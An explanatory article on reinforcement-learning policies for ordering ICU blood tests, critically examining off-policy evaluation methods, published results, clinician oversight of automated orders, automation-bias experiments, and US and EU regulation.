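Mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation, is harder to see on dark skin. Suppose two groups of 200 patients, one light-skinned and one dark-skinned, all have poor circulation, and 120 in each group have a high lactate. Nurses notice mottling more often in the light-skinned group, and staff test 90% of those patients but 50% of the dark-skinned group. The records then contain 108 high results for the light-skinned group and 60 for the dark-skinned group. A program that treats a missing result as a sign that the patient is well, and can infer a patient's group from something in the record, would learn that dark-skinned patients need the test less. The same could happen to patients who do not share a language with the staff, or who have no family at the bedside to report a problem.

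There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with blood tests in intensive care. Shahin and colleagues cite earlier work in which algorithms became unfair because they used a measure affected by unequal access to care to estimate need. Blood test orders can be such a measure. Agniel and colleagues suggest that policy makers could search ordering patterns for unequal access, but their analysis adjusts for race and does not answer the question. The main results for the three ordering systems are averages over all patients, so they would hide a higher rate of omissions in one group.

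Random checks could slowly reveal such a group. If it makes up a tenth of the patients, about 30 of every 300 checks will be on its members, and 30 normal results would still be compatible with a 10% rate of missed abnormal values. To learn as much about this group as about the rest, the hospital would have to check its members more often. This would mean drawing more blood from them to correct a fault that may have started because they were tested too little.

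## Estimating a policy's performance from old records

Random checks on skipped tests can begin only once a policy is running. Before that, developers have to estimate its performance from the records of patients whose clinicians chose the tests. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it estimates what would have happened to those patients if the policy had ordered the tests instead.

The woman with pneumonia had lactate tests at 06:00 and 10:00. A policy might have skipped the first and ordered one at 08:00 instead. Her record contains no 08:00 result, and it doesn't show whether the team would have treated her two hours sooner. Researchers can check a forecast of death against whether the patient dies, but they cannot observe what would have happened to this woman under the policy's schedule.

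Researchers have two main ways to address this problem. They can look for patients whom clinicians happened to test as the policy would have, or fit a model that predicts the results of decisions the clinicians did not make.

### Reweighting the patients who match

Importance sampling estimates a policy's performance from the patients whose clinicians did what the policy would have done. Suppose 100 patients have the same record, clinicians ordered lactate for 20 of them, and the policy would order it for all 100. The 20 tested patients then represent all 100, so each gets a weight of five and the other 80 get a weight of zero.

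A stay contains many decisions, and the weights multiply:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that clinicians do. If Gᵢ is the total reward recorded during stay i, the weighted form of the estimate is

value = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A simpler form divides by the number of stays, n. It is correct on average if b is correct, but one stay with a very large weight can change the estimate greatly. The weighted form always falls within the range of rewards that clinicians achieved, but it is somewhat biased, especially when few stays match. If only one stay matches, the estimate is that patient's total reward.

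Nobody knows b, so researchers estimate it from the same records, and small errors compound. If a model puts the clinicians' probabilities 5% too low at every hour, the weight after 48 hours is about ten times too large. Importance sampling also assumes that the record contains every reason behind an order, which is false for the patient with mottled skin.

### How few stays match

When a policy gives a fixed yes or no at each hour, a single disagreement with the clinicians makes the weight zero and removes the rest of the stay from the estimate. If such a policy agrees with clinicians in 90% of hourly decisions and the disagreements fall at random, about 0.6% of two-day stays (0.9⁴⁸) will match throughout.

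Cheng and colleagues tested their policy on 2,424 stays, so the policy would match the clinicians' decisions for two full days in about 15 of them. The test set contains more than 350,000 hourly steps, so the average stay lasts about six days. Over six days, roughly one stay in four million would match. In practice, disagreements probably cluster in certain patients, so more stays would match. But these would mostly involve patients about whom the policy and the clinicians agree anyway, so they show little about what the policy would change.

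Agreement of 90% is also less impressive than it sounds. Clinicians ordered 22,172 white cell counts in those 350,000 hours, or about one every 16 hours, so a policy that never ordered the test would agree with them about 94% of the time.

The stays that do match carry very unequal weights. If clinicians order lactate in 4% of hours for a certain kind of patient, each matching order multiplies the weight by 25, while each matching decision not to order multiplies it by only 1.04. The *effective sample size* measures how much information is left:

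effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose 14 of the 15 matching stays have a weight of 1 and the last, with one extra matching order, has a weight of 25. The effective sample size is then 39²/639, or about 2.4, so the estimate from a test set of 2,424 patients is about as precise as one from a trial with two or three patients.

Cheng and colleagues used a per-step version, which weights each hour's reward only by the decisions up to that point. This makes the estimates for the early hours more reliable, because more stays still match the policy then. At 90% agreement per hour, 28% of stays still match after 12 hours and 8% after 24. But they set the discount factor to 1 for the evaluation, so the late hours, when almost no stays match, count as much as the early ones. They don't report an effective sample size.

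A smaller concern is that the printed formula weights each hour using only the decisions before it, although that hour's cost and information scores depend on the order placed during it. If the program did the same, the estimate of the policy's performance partly reflects the clinicians' orders. The problem may only be an error in the notation.

By this estimate, the learned policy beat the recorded clinicians on all four scores for all four tests. Cheng and colleagues also compared it with policies that ordered tests at random, a useful check that few others make. The learned policy beat random ordering on at least two of the three scores other than cost for white cell count, creatinine and urea, but not for lactate. They suggest that lactate orders were too sparse for a stable estimate. That is plausible, but if the estimate is too noisy to distinguish the learned policy from random ordering,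 it can't show that the policy beats clinicians either.

### Predicting what nobody did

Regression-based estimation avoids the shortage of matching stays by fitting a model to all of them. A common form resembles the training method described at the start, with one change:

Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

During training, the program uses the best-looking action in the next state, but during evaluation it uses the action that the policy under test would choose. The policy's estimated value is then the average of Q over patients' first states.

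Such an estimate is usually much steadier, because every patient contributes. But the model returns a number even when the records don't support it. If clinicians never left a certain kind of patient untested for two days, the model extrapolates from patients they did leave untested, who were probably healthier. If developers use similar models for training and evaluation, both can also contain the same error, so that the policy learns to exploit it and the evaluation overestimates the policy's performance.

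*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (Simha, Ortholand and colleagues, 2026) used records from 82,480 MIMIC-IV admissions to study another intensive care decision, when to discharge a patient. It estimated what would happen if a unit discharged patients by a fixed rule, by fitting models to the records and simulating each patient forward in 12-hour steps. Under the clinicians' own decisions, the simulated 90-day mortality was 19.1%, close to the 20.1% in the data.

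Simha and colleagues then tried a cautious rule that kept patients in intensive care until every vital sign and laboratory value met a threshold. The estimated mortality was 86.0% (confidence interval 83.4% to 89.4%), and patients stayed for 41 days on average. When the researchers split the decisions by type, they found no discharges on which clinicians and the rule agreed. Overlap had looked good because clinicians' decisions matched the rule at least 60% of the time, but nearly all of those matches were decisions to keep patients in intensive care.

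The narrow interval measures how much the estimate would vary if the same model were applied to another sample of patients, not whether the model is right about situations that never occurred. The error was obvious in this case because the estimate was absurd. But a second rule, which discharged patients early, appeared to reduce mortality by a believable and statistically significant 1.2 percentage points, although fewer than ten discharges matched it at each step after the first 12 hours. An error of that size would make a test-ordering policy look successful.

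For laboratory tests, overlap between the policy and past decisions can similarly look high because they agree on the many hours in which nobody orders anything. Developers should therefore report overlap separately for hours when the policy would order a test and hours when it would not.

Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. For a single decision, the formula is

value = average of [Q(s, π(s)) + w (r − Q(s, a))]

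A doubly robust estimate averages a model's predicted outcomes under the policy for all patients, then corrects that average using the model's weighted errors on patients whose recorded test orders match the policy's. In large samples, the estimate is accurate if either the model or the weights are correct. Neither the model nor the correction helps if no patients match, or if clinicians acted on information that was not in the record.

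### The 31% saving

For their main result, Chang and colleagues report that their policies needed 31% fewer measurements than clinicians for the same information gain, or achieved three times the gain at the same cost. They used a regression estimator to calculate both figures, so the figures are only as accurate as the model's predictions.

Even if the predictions are right, a policy could avoid 31% of the measurements without reducing blood draws, because the 39 measurements include heart rate and other vital signs. According to the paper's appendix, the policy data also covered only the last 24 hours of patients' lives, so the comparison is with how clinicians monitored dying patients. Some of those patients were probably in crisis and measured constantly, while others may have been receiving comfort care.

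The paper's tables also disagree with each other. One shows phosphate, a blood test, being measured 30 times as often as heart rate, but another shows 22 times as many heart-rate readings as phosphate results. Until someone reconciles these figures, the paper is not a reliable guide to which measurements the policy would avoid.

Choosing the best-looking of many policies can make its estimate even more optimistic. If 150 policies are equally good and their estimates differ only by random error, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard errors on average. Chang and colleagues' 150 policies differed in their settings and presumably in quality, so this figure may not apply to them. Estimating the chosen policy's performance again on fresh patients removes this effect, but not any bias in the estimator.

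Ji and colleagues later applied the same method to the ten blood tests in ExOSITO. Goldenberg is an author of both papers, so the later version was not entirely the work of competitors. In the table, cost is given as a share of the price of all ten tests, and gain is Chang and colleagues' measure, based on changes in the predicted risk of death.

| Source of orders | Cost, MIMIC-IV | Gain, MIMIC-IV | Cost, HiRID | Gain, HiRID |
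|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded clinicians | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.03 |
| Chang and colleagues' method, cheaper version | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Chang and colleagues' method, costlier version | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.74 | 1.19 |
| ExOSITO with overlap constraint | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.05 |

At about the same gain, the saving on blood tests was about 7% on both datasets, far below 31%. No result in the table comes close to three times the gain at equal cost. The costlier version gained 41% more than clinicians on MIMIC-IV at 19% higher cost, and 16% more on HiRID at 35% higher cost. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because one counted measurements, the other priced them, and the patients differed. Still, the later figure of about 7% is more relevant to a hospital that wants to draw less blood.

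ExOSITO's training did not use mortality, yet in the table its constrained policy scored about as well on this mortality-based gain as the clinicians and the cheaper version did. Ji and colleagues conclude that mortality is an unsuitable reward for ordering tests. The scores would also be similar if the measure could not distinguish one reasonable ordering policy from another.

### How the 2018 order counts came about

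Besides importance sampling, Cheng and colleagues compared their policy with clinicians in ways that are easier to picture. In the test set, the policy recommended 12,358 white cell counts where clinicians had ordered 22,172, a reduction of 44%. For lactate the reduction was 27%. The policy's head start before treatment comes from these averages:

| Test | Clinicians' first order before treatment (hours) | Policy's first recommendation (hours) | Difference (hours) |
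|---|---|---|---|
| White cell count | 9.1 | 13.2 | 4.1 |
| Creatinine | 7.9 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Urea | 8.0 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| Lactate | 14.4 | 15.9 | 1.5 |

The order counts depend on the merging rule, which keeps only the first of several recommendations when no clinician's order falls between them. For example, if clinicians tested at 06:00 and 18:00 and the policy recommended tests at 08:00, 11:00 and 15:00, the three recommendations count as one order.

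They merged the requests because the record does not show the result of an 08:00 test, so the policy still sees an old value at 11:00 and may request a test that would already have been done. Counting all three requests would therefore be unfair to the policy. Counting only one assumes that it would have requested no further test until 18:00, which is generous, especially over long gaps. Because they tuned the policy so that its total before merging matched the clinicians' total, the true reduction in white cell count tests probably lies between zero and 44%.

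Merging also limits how many recommendations are counted. Each gap between clinicians' orders can add at most one, as can the periods before the first order and after the last. Clinicians ordered 22,172 white cell counts over 2,424 stays, so the maximum for that test is 22,172 + 2,424, or 24,596. A policy that recommended the test every hour would therefore appear to order at most 11% more tests than clinicians did, instead of about 16 times as many.

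That hourly policy would also have the best possible lead times, because the 48-hour look-back would give it a lead of 48 hours or the time since admission, whichever is shorter. Clinicians tested these patients two or three times a day, so for anyone already in the unit for two days, the earliest order in the window would usually fall more than 30 hours before treatment. The averages of 8 to 14 hours in the table therefore suggest that many treatments began soon after admission. Part of the policy's lead may come from recommending tests as soon as a patient is admitted, which a one-line rule could do just as well.

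Neither figure accounts for the fact that the policy's inputs at every hour included results from tests that clinicians had ordered and that it might have skipped. With 44% fewer orders, it would have had to choose tests using older results.

### What the missing tests allow

von Kleist and colleagues developed a more careful framework for policies that choose which measurements to take. They consider a system that acquires some measurements and then makes a diagnosis, and they ask what the measurements and the wrong diagnoses would cost if a hospital used it. The answer depends on two assumptions. One is no unobserved confounding, the assumption that the mottled skin breaks. The other, *no direct effect*, means that taking a measurement does not change the patient's underlying values, then or later.

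| What holds | Usable methods | Stays that can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Only no unobserved confounding | Offline reinforcement learning estimators, such as importance sampling | Those where clinicians ordered exactly what the policy would |
| Only no direct effect | Methods for missing data, followed by simulation | For reweighting, those where clinicians measured everything |
| Both | The semi-offline method | Those where clinicians ordered at least what the policy would |
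| Neither | None | None |

The semi-offline method rests on a simple observation. If clinicians measured both lactate and creatinine and the policy wants only lactate, a researcher can hide the creatinine result and let the policy carry on. The reverse is impossible, because nobody can reveal a result that does not exist. The program therefore simulates the policy on each stay, blocks any request for a missing result, and afterwards reweights the stays to correct for the blocking. At each step the weight, before an adjustment for how the simulation chose its actions, is

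1 / (probability that clinicians ordered at least the tests the policy wants)

if they did so, and zero otherwise.

In the group where clinicians tested 20 of 100 patients, the estimate for a policy that skips lactate can now use all 100, while ordinary importance sampling uses only the 80 untested patients. The estimate for a policy that orders lactate can still use only 20. The method therefore helps most with policies that order fewer tests than clinicians do, which is the purpose of the ordering systems. In the 90% example, suppose half the disagreements are hours when clinicians tested and the policy would not. Those hours no longer rule out a stay, so the share of usable two-day stays rises from 0.6% to 8.5%, or about 207 of the 2,424. In related work that von Kleist and colleagues cite, assuming no direct effect made importance weighting 50 times as data-efficient.

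They tested their estimators in five experiments on artificial data, where they knew the right answer:

- When both assumptions held and the data had enough variety, the semi-offline estimates came close to the truth. They needed fewer patients than the alternatives for a policy that took half the measurements, but had no advantage for one that took them all. The doubly robust version stayed accurate when either of its two models was wrong.
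- When only 7 patients in 100,000 had every measurement, no weighting method gave an accurate answer for the policy that measures everything.
- When clinicians always took one of the measurements, ordinary importance sampling failed for policies that might skip it, while the other weighting methods still worked.
- When clinicians acted on unrecorded information, the semi-offline estimates remained fairly accurate. Von Kleist and colleagues warn that the damage may be worse in real applications.
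- When measuring changed the patient's values, every method except ordinary importance sampling was badly wrong, and even that one was slightly off.

These conditions are favourable because the model of the clinicians' decisions had the correct mathematical form, which nobody can guarantee for a real unit. In the first experiment, two popular shortcuts gave biased estimates even when the assumptions held. One fills in missing results with the average value and then lets the policy "measure" them. The other blocks requests for missing results without correcting for this later.

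Neither assumption is safe in intensive care, because clinicians act on unrecorded signs and on the test results themselves. Strictly speaking, a long sequence of ICU orders therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table. The framework is more credible over a short window, for example when assessing whether a smaller morning panel would worsen a prediction made before anyone has acted on the results. It covers the accuracy of a diagnosis and the cost of reaching it, but not whether patients would have received better treatment.

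### Policies that the estimates cannot tell apart

Newer learning algorithms have not solved these problems. In 2024, Ji and other researchers applied updated methods to Chang and colleagues' framework and found no significant differences between the resulting policies. They attribute this to limits in the clinicians' recorded behaviour and to a reward based only on mortality. Patients could still fare quite differently under two policies if the estimates are too noisy to separate them.

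Research on ICU drug treatment has run into the same difficulty. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared three policies for drugs that raise blood pressure. One imitated clinicians, and the other two used methods designed to learn cautiously from records. Estimates from weighted importance sampling and from a regression estimator both varied substantially, and the policies' confidence intervals overlapped. A hospital could not tell from these results whether the other two policies were any better than the one that imitated clinicians.

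Estimators can also rank policies in the same order but give very different values for them. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (2026), three estimators placed the learned policy above the clinicians' policy, but their estimates of its value were 9.18, 18.42 and 17.80. The shared ranking is some support for the policy, but less than three independent results would provide, because all three estimates come from the same records and would share any distortion from unrecorded reasons for treatment.

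Ji and colleagues decided against off-policy evaluation for ExOSITO and gave two reasons. The records contain no true measure of how useful a test was to the clinician, so there is no outcome to estimate. Clinicians also did not try the full range of possible orders, so many sets of tests appear too rarely in the data for a reliable estimate.

The lack of an outcome is the more serious obstacle, and no statistical method removes it. The lack of support matters less for the version with the overlap constraint. ExOSITO makes one independent decision per day, so its weights would not multiply over 48 steps. Ji and colleagues could have estimated something narrower, such as how many abnormal results the policy's orders would have found.

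They scored the policy with their own utility formula instead. Anyone can calculate this score for any set of tests, including sets that no clinician ever ordered. But the formula and the policy rely on the same forecast. If the forecast misses a coming fall in haemoglobin, nothing prompts the policy to order a blood count, and its score doesn't drop when it omits one.

### Checks to ask for

Developers should report the effective sample size beside every weighted estimate, for each test and at several points in the stay, because an average over the whole stay can hide the point at which too little data remains. For regression estimates, which have no weights, they can give the number of recorded decisions that match the policy's, counting orders and non-orders separately. If a policy would leave patients on a blood thinner without an INR test for three days, a reader needs to know how many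 such patients clinicians left untested for that long.

The next step is to compare the learned policy with simple baselines, which take almost no effort to run. They should include a policy that never orders the test, one that orders it every hour, one that orders it once each morning, one that orders it at random as often as clinicians do, and one that imitates clinicians. If the hourly policy scores well, as it would on Cheng and colleagues' order counts and lead times, the measure is flawed. Where written clinical rules exist, the comparison should include them too.

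Von Kleist and colleagues advise using several estimators together when the assumptions are uncertain. It is most useful to combine estimators that fail in different ways, such as importance sampling, which becomes unstable when overlap is poor, and regression, which stays stable but may be wrong. A large disagreement between estimates is a reason to withhold the claim, as in Bansal and Sharma's study, where the best method differed between the two estimates. Researchers should also fit the models on different patients from those used for the final estimate, and settle the analysis before they see which policy performs best.

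None of this accounts for hidden reasons for testing, so developers should also calculate how strong those reasons would have to be to overturn the result. In the invented group of 1,000 patients with identical records, clinicians tested 340 and found high lactate in 116. Γ (gamma) is the odds that clinicians test a patient whose lactate is high, divided by the odds that they test a patient with the same record whose lactate is not. If Γ is 1, patients with the same record are equally likely to be tested whether or not their lactate is high. For any larger value, an analyst can calculate how many untested patients have high lactate, and so how many high results a policy would find if it chose 340 patients at random.

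| Γ | High lactate among untested patients | High results a random policy would find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 116 |
| 2 | 21% | 86 |
| 4 | 11% | 65 |
| 7.25 | 7% | 54 |

The true value in that example was 7.25 because the nurses' view of the skin was such a strong guide. Even at a Γ of 2, the random policy finds a quarter fewer high results than the clinicians did.

We cannot tell from the records which row is right, but clinicians can suggest a plausible range for each test. The range is probably narrow for a potassium test in the routine morning panel and wide for a lactate test ordered at three in the afternoon.

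## Clinician oversight of automated ordering

Researchers cannot tell from stored records how many needed tests a policy would omit, so plans for using one rely on clinicians to catch its mistakes. How likely clinicians are to catch them depends on how the software presents its decisions and what happens when nobody responds.

### Four ways to place an order

A hospital can connect the same trained policy to its ordering system in four main ways.

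| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | If nobody acts | Who can notice an omitted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion on request | A list of tests, after asking for it | The clinicians' own orders stand | The clinician who asked |
| Pre-filled order set | A form with some tests already ticked | Nothing goes to the laboratory | The clinician who signs the form |
| Order that goes ahead unless stopped | A notice of the planned tests and a deadline for changes | The software's orders go ahead | Anyone who reads the notice in time |
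| Ordering without review | Results as they arrive | The software's orders go ahead | Someone who looks for a result and finds none |

A policy that suggests tests only when a doctor asks can do little harm, but it doesn't help patients whose doctors never ask. A pre-filled order set covers every patient and still needs a clinician's signature. The layout of the form matters a great deal, because the clinician can see the four tests the policy left out if the form lists all ten of ExOSITO's tests with six ticked, but has to remember them if it lists only the six.

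When orders go ahead unless a doctor stops them, a doctor who spends the morning treating a cardiac arrest approves the orders for every other patient on the unit by default. If nobody reviews the orders at all, doctors may not discover that a test such as today's lactate was omitted until they open the chart to look for the result.

Some units already restrict tests by fixed rules. Devis and colleagues describe a 33-bed unit that introduced minimum intervals between repeat tests of 72 hours for liver tests and 24 hours for C-reactive protein. Testing fell by 22%. The unit then replaced the intervals with a limit of three blood draws a week, and testing fell to 33% below its original level. Fixed limits are crude, but all staff can learn them and plan around them. A learned policy's orders vary from patient to patient, so staff cannot predict which test will be missing.

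### Why a missing order is harder to catch

Suppose the policy lists six tests for a woman with pneumonia, including creatine kinase, which she does not need, but omitting lactate, which she does. The doctor sees creatine kinase on the list, the nurse on the tube label, and the laboratory on the request. If each independently has an even chance of questioning the test, it gets past all three one time in eight. Only the doctor is well placed to notice that lactate is missing, so with the same even chance the omission gets through half the time. It probably gets through more often than that, because a wrong item on a list is easier to spot than a missing one.

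*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it: following wrong advice and failing to act because nothing prompted the person to. An ordering policy that omits a test can lead clinicians to make the second kind of error.

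However, staff do not cancel an order just because they can see it. In the Ontario audit, about half of the tests the laboratory processed were ones the attending physician had not called essential, though any of the staff could have seen those orders. People tend to leave a default in place. This tendency now produces surplus tests, but under a policy that removes tests from the default, it would lead to missing tests.

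A hospital could let the software add tests that go ahead unless someone cancels them, but require a clinician's confirmation before it drops a test that staff have ordered. Only dropped tests produce savings, so every saving would require this extra step. The team could keep the work manageable by confirming all of a patient's proposed removals together on the morning ward round.

### How much to leave to clinicians

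Ji and colleagues object to replacing clinicians on grounds of legal and medical responsibility. They cite a sensitivity analysis of an algorithm for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but that analysis bears more on whether such software is reliable than on who is responsible for it. A stronger reason to keep clinicians in charge is that they know things the record lacks, such as how a patient's skin looks. Ji and colleagues present ExOSITO as a second opinion that encourages clinicians to reconsider their first choice of tests.

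Their own account of overtesting is also an argument for more automation. They describe clinicians with heavy patient loads who order as many tests as they can as a precaution, and they base their forecast on what a clinician would consider with time to think. A clinician too busy to think about an order will not have much time to review the software's list either.

Trials of simpler measures support this worry. Devis and colleagues describe a 25-bed unit that switched decision support for procalcitonin, a marker of infection, on and off in four-week periods. Staff ordered 0.807 tests per patient per day beforehand. The rate fell to 0.662 when the support was first switched on, but was 0.803 the second time. In a controlled trial with 307 patients, staff added a question to the daily checklist about which tests were medically necessary for the next day, but testing did not change significantly.

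Closer control had a larger effect. A controlled trial with 5,707 patients combined price information, review of requests and restrictions on particular tests. Testing was 59% below its original level during a year with supervision, 48% below during a second year without it, and 30% below in the seven months after the programme ended. The researchers found no increase in deaths, although mortality is too insensitive a measure to reveal rare omissions of needed tests.

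These results are good evidence that advice alone will not keep testing down. But the largest reduction came while people supervised the ordering, so the results do not show that software should make the final decision.

The review's table of trials records changes in testing, costs and safety outcomes, but not how often clinicians overrode a prompt. One trial provides indirect evidence. In a 15-bed unit that combined education with a prompt listing accepted reasons for testing, routine blood counts fell from 0.97 to 0.83 per patient per day, while non-routine counts rose from 0.37 to 0.40. Clinicians may therefore have reordered about a fifth of the tests they had dropped, which would be a good sign because it would suggest they were still using their judgement.

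### How physicians respond to unsafe advice

The closest experiment to an order that goes ahead unless a clinician stops it took place in a simulated ICU in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 physicians to treat six patients with sepsis each, using a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a computer's recommendation and chose again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

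The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each physician saw six, of which four were safe and two were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion without stopping the treatment. Such a request would probably have led to the right decision if a senior colleague was available, which is less certain at night. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%.

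In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the physician to accept the recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, were persuaded and let the unsafe treatment proceed.

ExOSITO's constrained policy missed about 13 required tests a day in a unit of 20 patients. If staff caught those omissions as often as the London physicians stopped unsafe doses, about two a day would still go uncorrected. Several features of the experiment suggest that staff would catch fewer. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could inflate the share stopped, whereas a missing lactate test does not look extreme. The physicians had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients. They had also examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the advice, whereas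 a doctor who opens a pre-filled order set has no list of their own to compare it with.

The experiment also shows why a hospital should be careful with override rates. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and physicians override safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as in London. They would stop about 8 of the unsafe recommendations and 287 of the safe ones, so 97% of their overrides would be of safe advice. Some of those overrides would be reasonable, because experts disagree about the best doses in sepsis. But the hospital could learn little from a high override rate about whether staff were catching the dangerous cases. A low rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the advice is good or that staff aren't reading it.

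In a larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult written cases each, drawn from the Boston records. The advice came from a real model that had appeared to improve on clinicians' decisions overall when tested on old records, but had lost that advantage in some kinds of complex case. Five experts rated every possible treatment in advance, and the researchers measured how often physicians chose one with the top rating.

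| Form of advice | Top-rated choices | Top-rated choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice did significantly better or worse than no advice, although a single recommendation did significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor. Yet they did far better than they would have by always following it. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and these were usually better than treatments further from it. Sivaraman and colleagues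 think that disagreeing with a recommendation made physicians reconsider the case. One participant wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

The list of options to avoid is the nearest equivalent to a policy that recommends skipping tests, and it gave the most worrying result. When the list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. If advice to skip tests has the same effect, a doctor who would otherwise have ordered lactate may decide against it after seeing that the software left it out.

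### Showing the forecast behind an order

Developers often hope explanations will help clinicians spot bad advice. In the London simulation, the screen showed four explanations beside each recommendation: how much better the model rated it than the alternatives, the predicted effect on mortality, the most important patient data, and the most influential training examples. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the physicians looked.

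Physicians looked at the computer screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 glances in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. That difference could be due to chance, though with so few physicians the study could also have missed a real effect. The physicians did not look back at the patient or the chart more often after unsafe advice. They rated explanations in general as useful, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of the four types did not match how much they had looked at each, so a hospital cannot judge an explanation by asking staff whether they like it.

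Ji and colleagues explain ExOSITO's recommendations differently, by showing a forecast beside them. A predicted fall in haemoglobin is closer to how clinicians think than a ranking of input data. They also found that the policy ordered more of the related tests when they changed the record to show a blood transfusion, so it responds to at least some of the facts that clinicians would expect.

The forecast still explains only part of the policy's decision. The policy is a neural network that takes in the forecast together with 48 hours of patient data, and the display does not show how much each input affected the decision. A clinician can judge whether the forecast is plausible, but not whether the policy used it appropriately.

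A wrong forecast can also do harm by persuading a doctor not to order a test. Suppose a patient's haemoglobin has been steady at 9.5 g/dL and an ulcer starts to bleed. The forecast remains flat, so the policy does not order a blood count. A doctor notices that the patient looks pale and would have ordered one, but sees the flat forecast on the screen and decides to wait. The explanation cannot reveal the error because it is based on the same forecast.

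Average accuracy is little help to staff deciding which forecasts to trust. Ji and colleagues sorted the forecast items into three groups by mean squared error, which averaged 0.006 for the group with lactate and troponin, 0.020 for the group with haemoglobin and potassium, and 0.080 for the group with creatinine and platelets. The low error in troponin's group may make troponin look easier to forecast than it is. The test data contain 5,656 troponin results and 917,866 heart-rate readings, and the model fills gaps with average values. If the error calculation includes the filled gaps, the model can score well by predicting the average for most hours.

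A safer display would start with the last measured value and its age, mark any values the software has filled in, and show the forecast as a range that widens as the last result gets older. It could also appear only after the clinician has named the tests they want. This takes a little longer, but it lets them start from their own judgment, as the London physicians did.

### US and EU rules in late 2026

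In the United States, software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA explained how it interprets these criteria in nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, 2026, which replaced a version from three weeks earlier. The law firm Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

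| What the software must do to fall outside device regulation | How an ordering policy would probably fare |
|---|---|
| Avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment | Single laboratory results are acceptable, but two days of hourly heart rates probably form a pattern |
| Use medical information about the patient or from accepted sources | Laboratory results and diagnoses qualify |
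| Support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it | A list of options qualifies, but automatic ordering does not |
| Let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation independently | This is hard for a neural network, and harder when a decision is urgent |

The FDA's examples of software outside device regulation include an alert that flags a redundant test order and advises stopping it, standard order sets for admission to critical care, and a prioritised list of diagnostic tests based on symptoms. ExOSITO and the system of Cheng and colleagues would probably be regulated as devices, because both analyse repeated readings from bedside monitors.

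In a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), FDA staff gave a further example of a device: software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. Chang and colleagues built their policy on a forecast of death within 24 hours but used the forecast to choose measurements, so it is unclear from this example how the FDA would treat their policy. The staff also confirmed that the agency considers time pressure and the level of automation when it decides whether clinicians can really review a recommendation. Moving from advice to automatic ordering can therefore change a system's legal status even if the trained policy stays the same.

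In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment decisions. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which generally include AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. These systems must allow people to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus were in force by late July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the high-risk duties do not yet apply and now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among those products. A European hospital that starts using an ordering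 policy in 2027 would probably do so before the AI Act's oversight duties cover it.

Neither set of rules settles who is responsible when an omitted test harms a patient. Developers usually say that responsibility stays with doctors. For example, a German project led by the Charité hospital in Berlin is building ICU dashboards that make recommendations but leave clinical responsibility with physicians (idw, *Intensivmedizin*, 2026). This is reasonable if the doctor sees the recommendation and has time to judge it, but much less fair if software drops a test overnight and the doctor never learns of it. The people who chose the defaults, usually the hospital and the developer, should answer for what happens when nobody acts.

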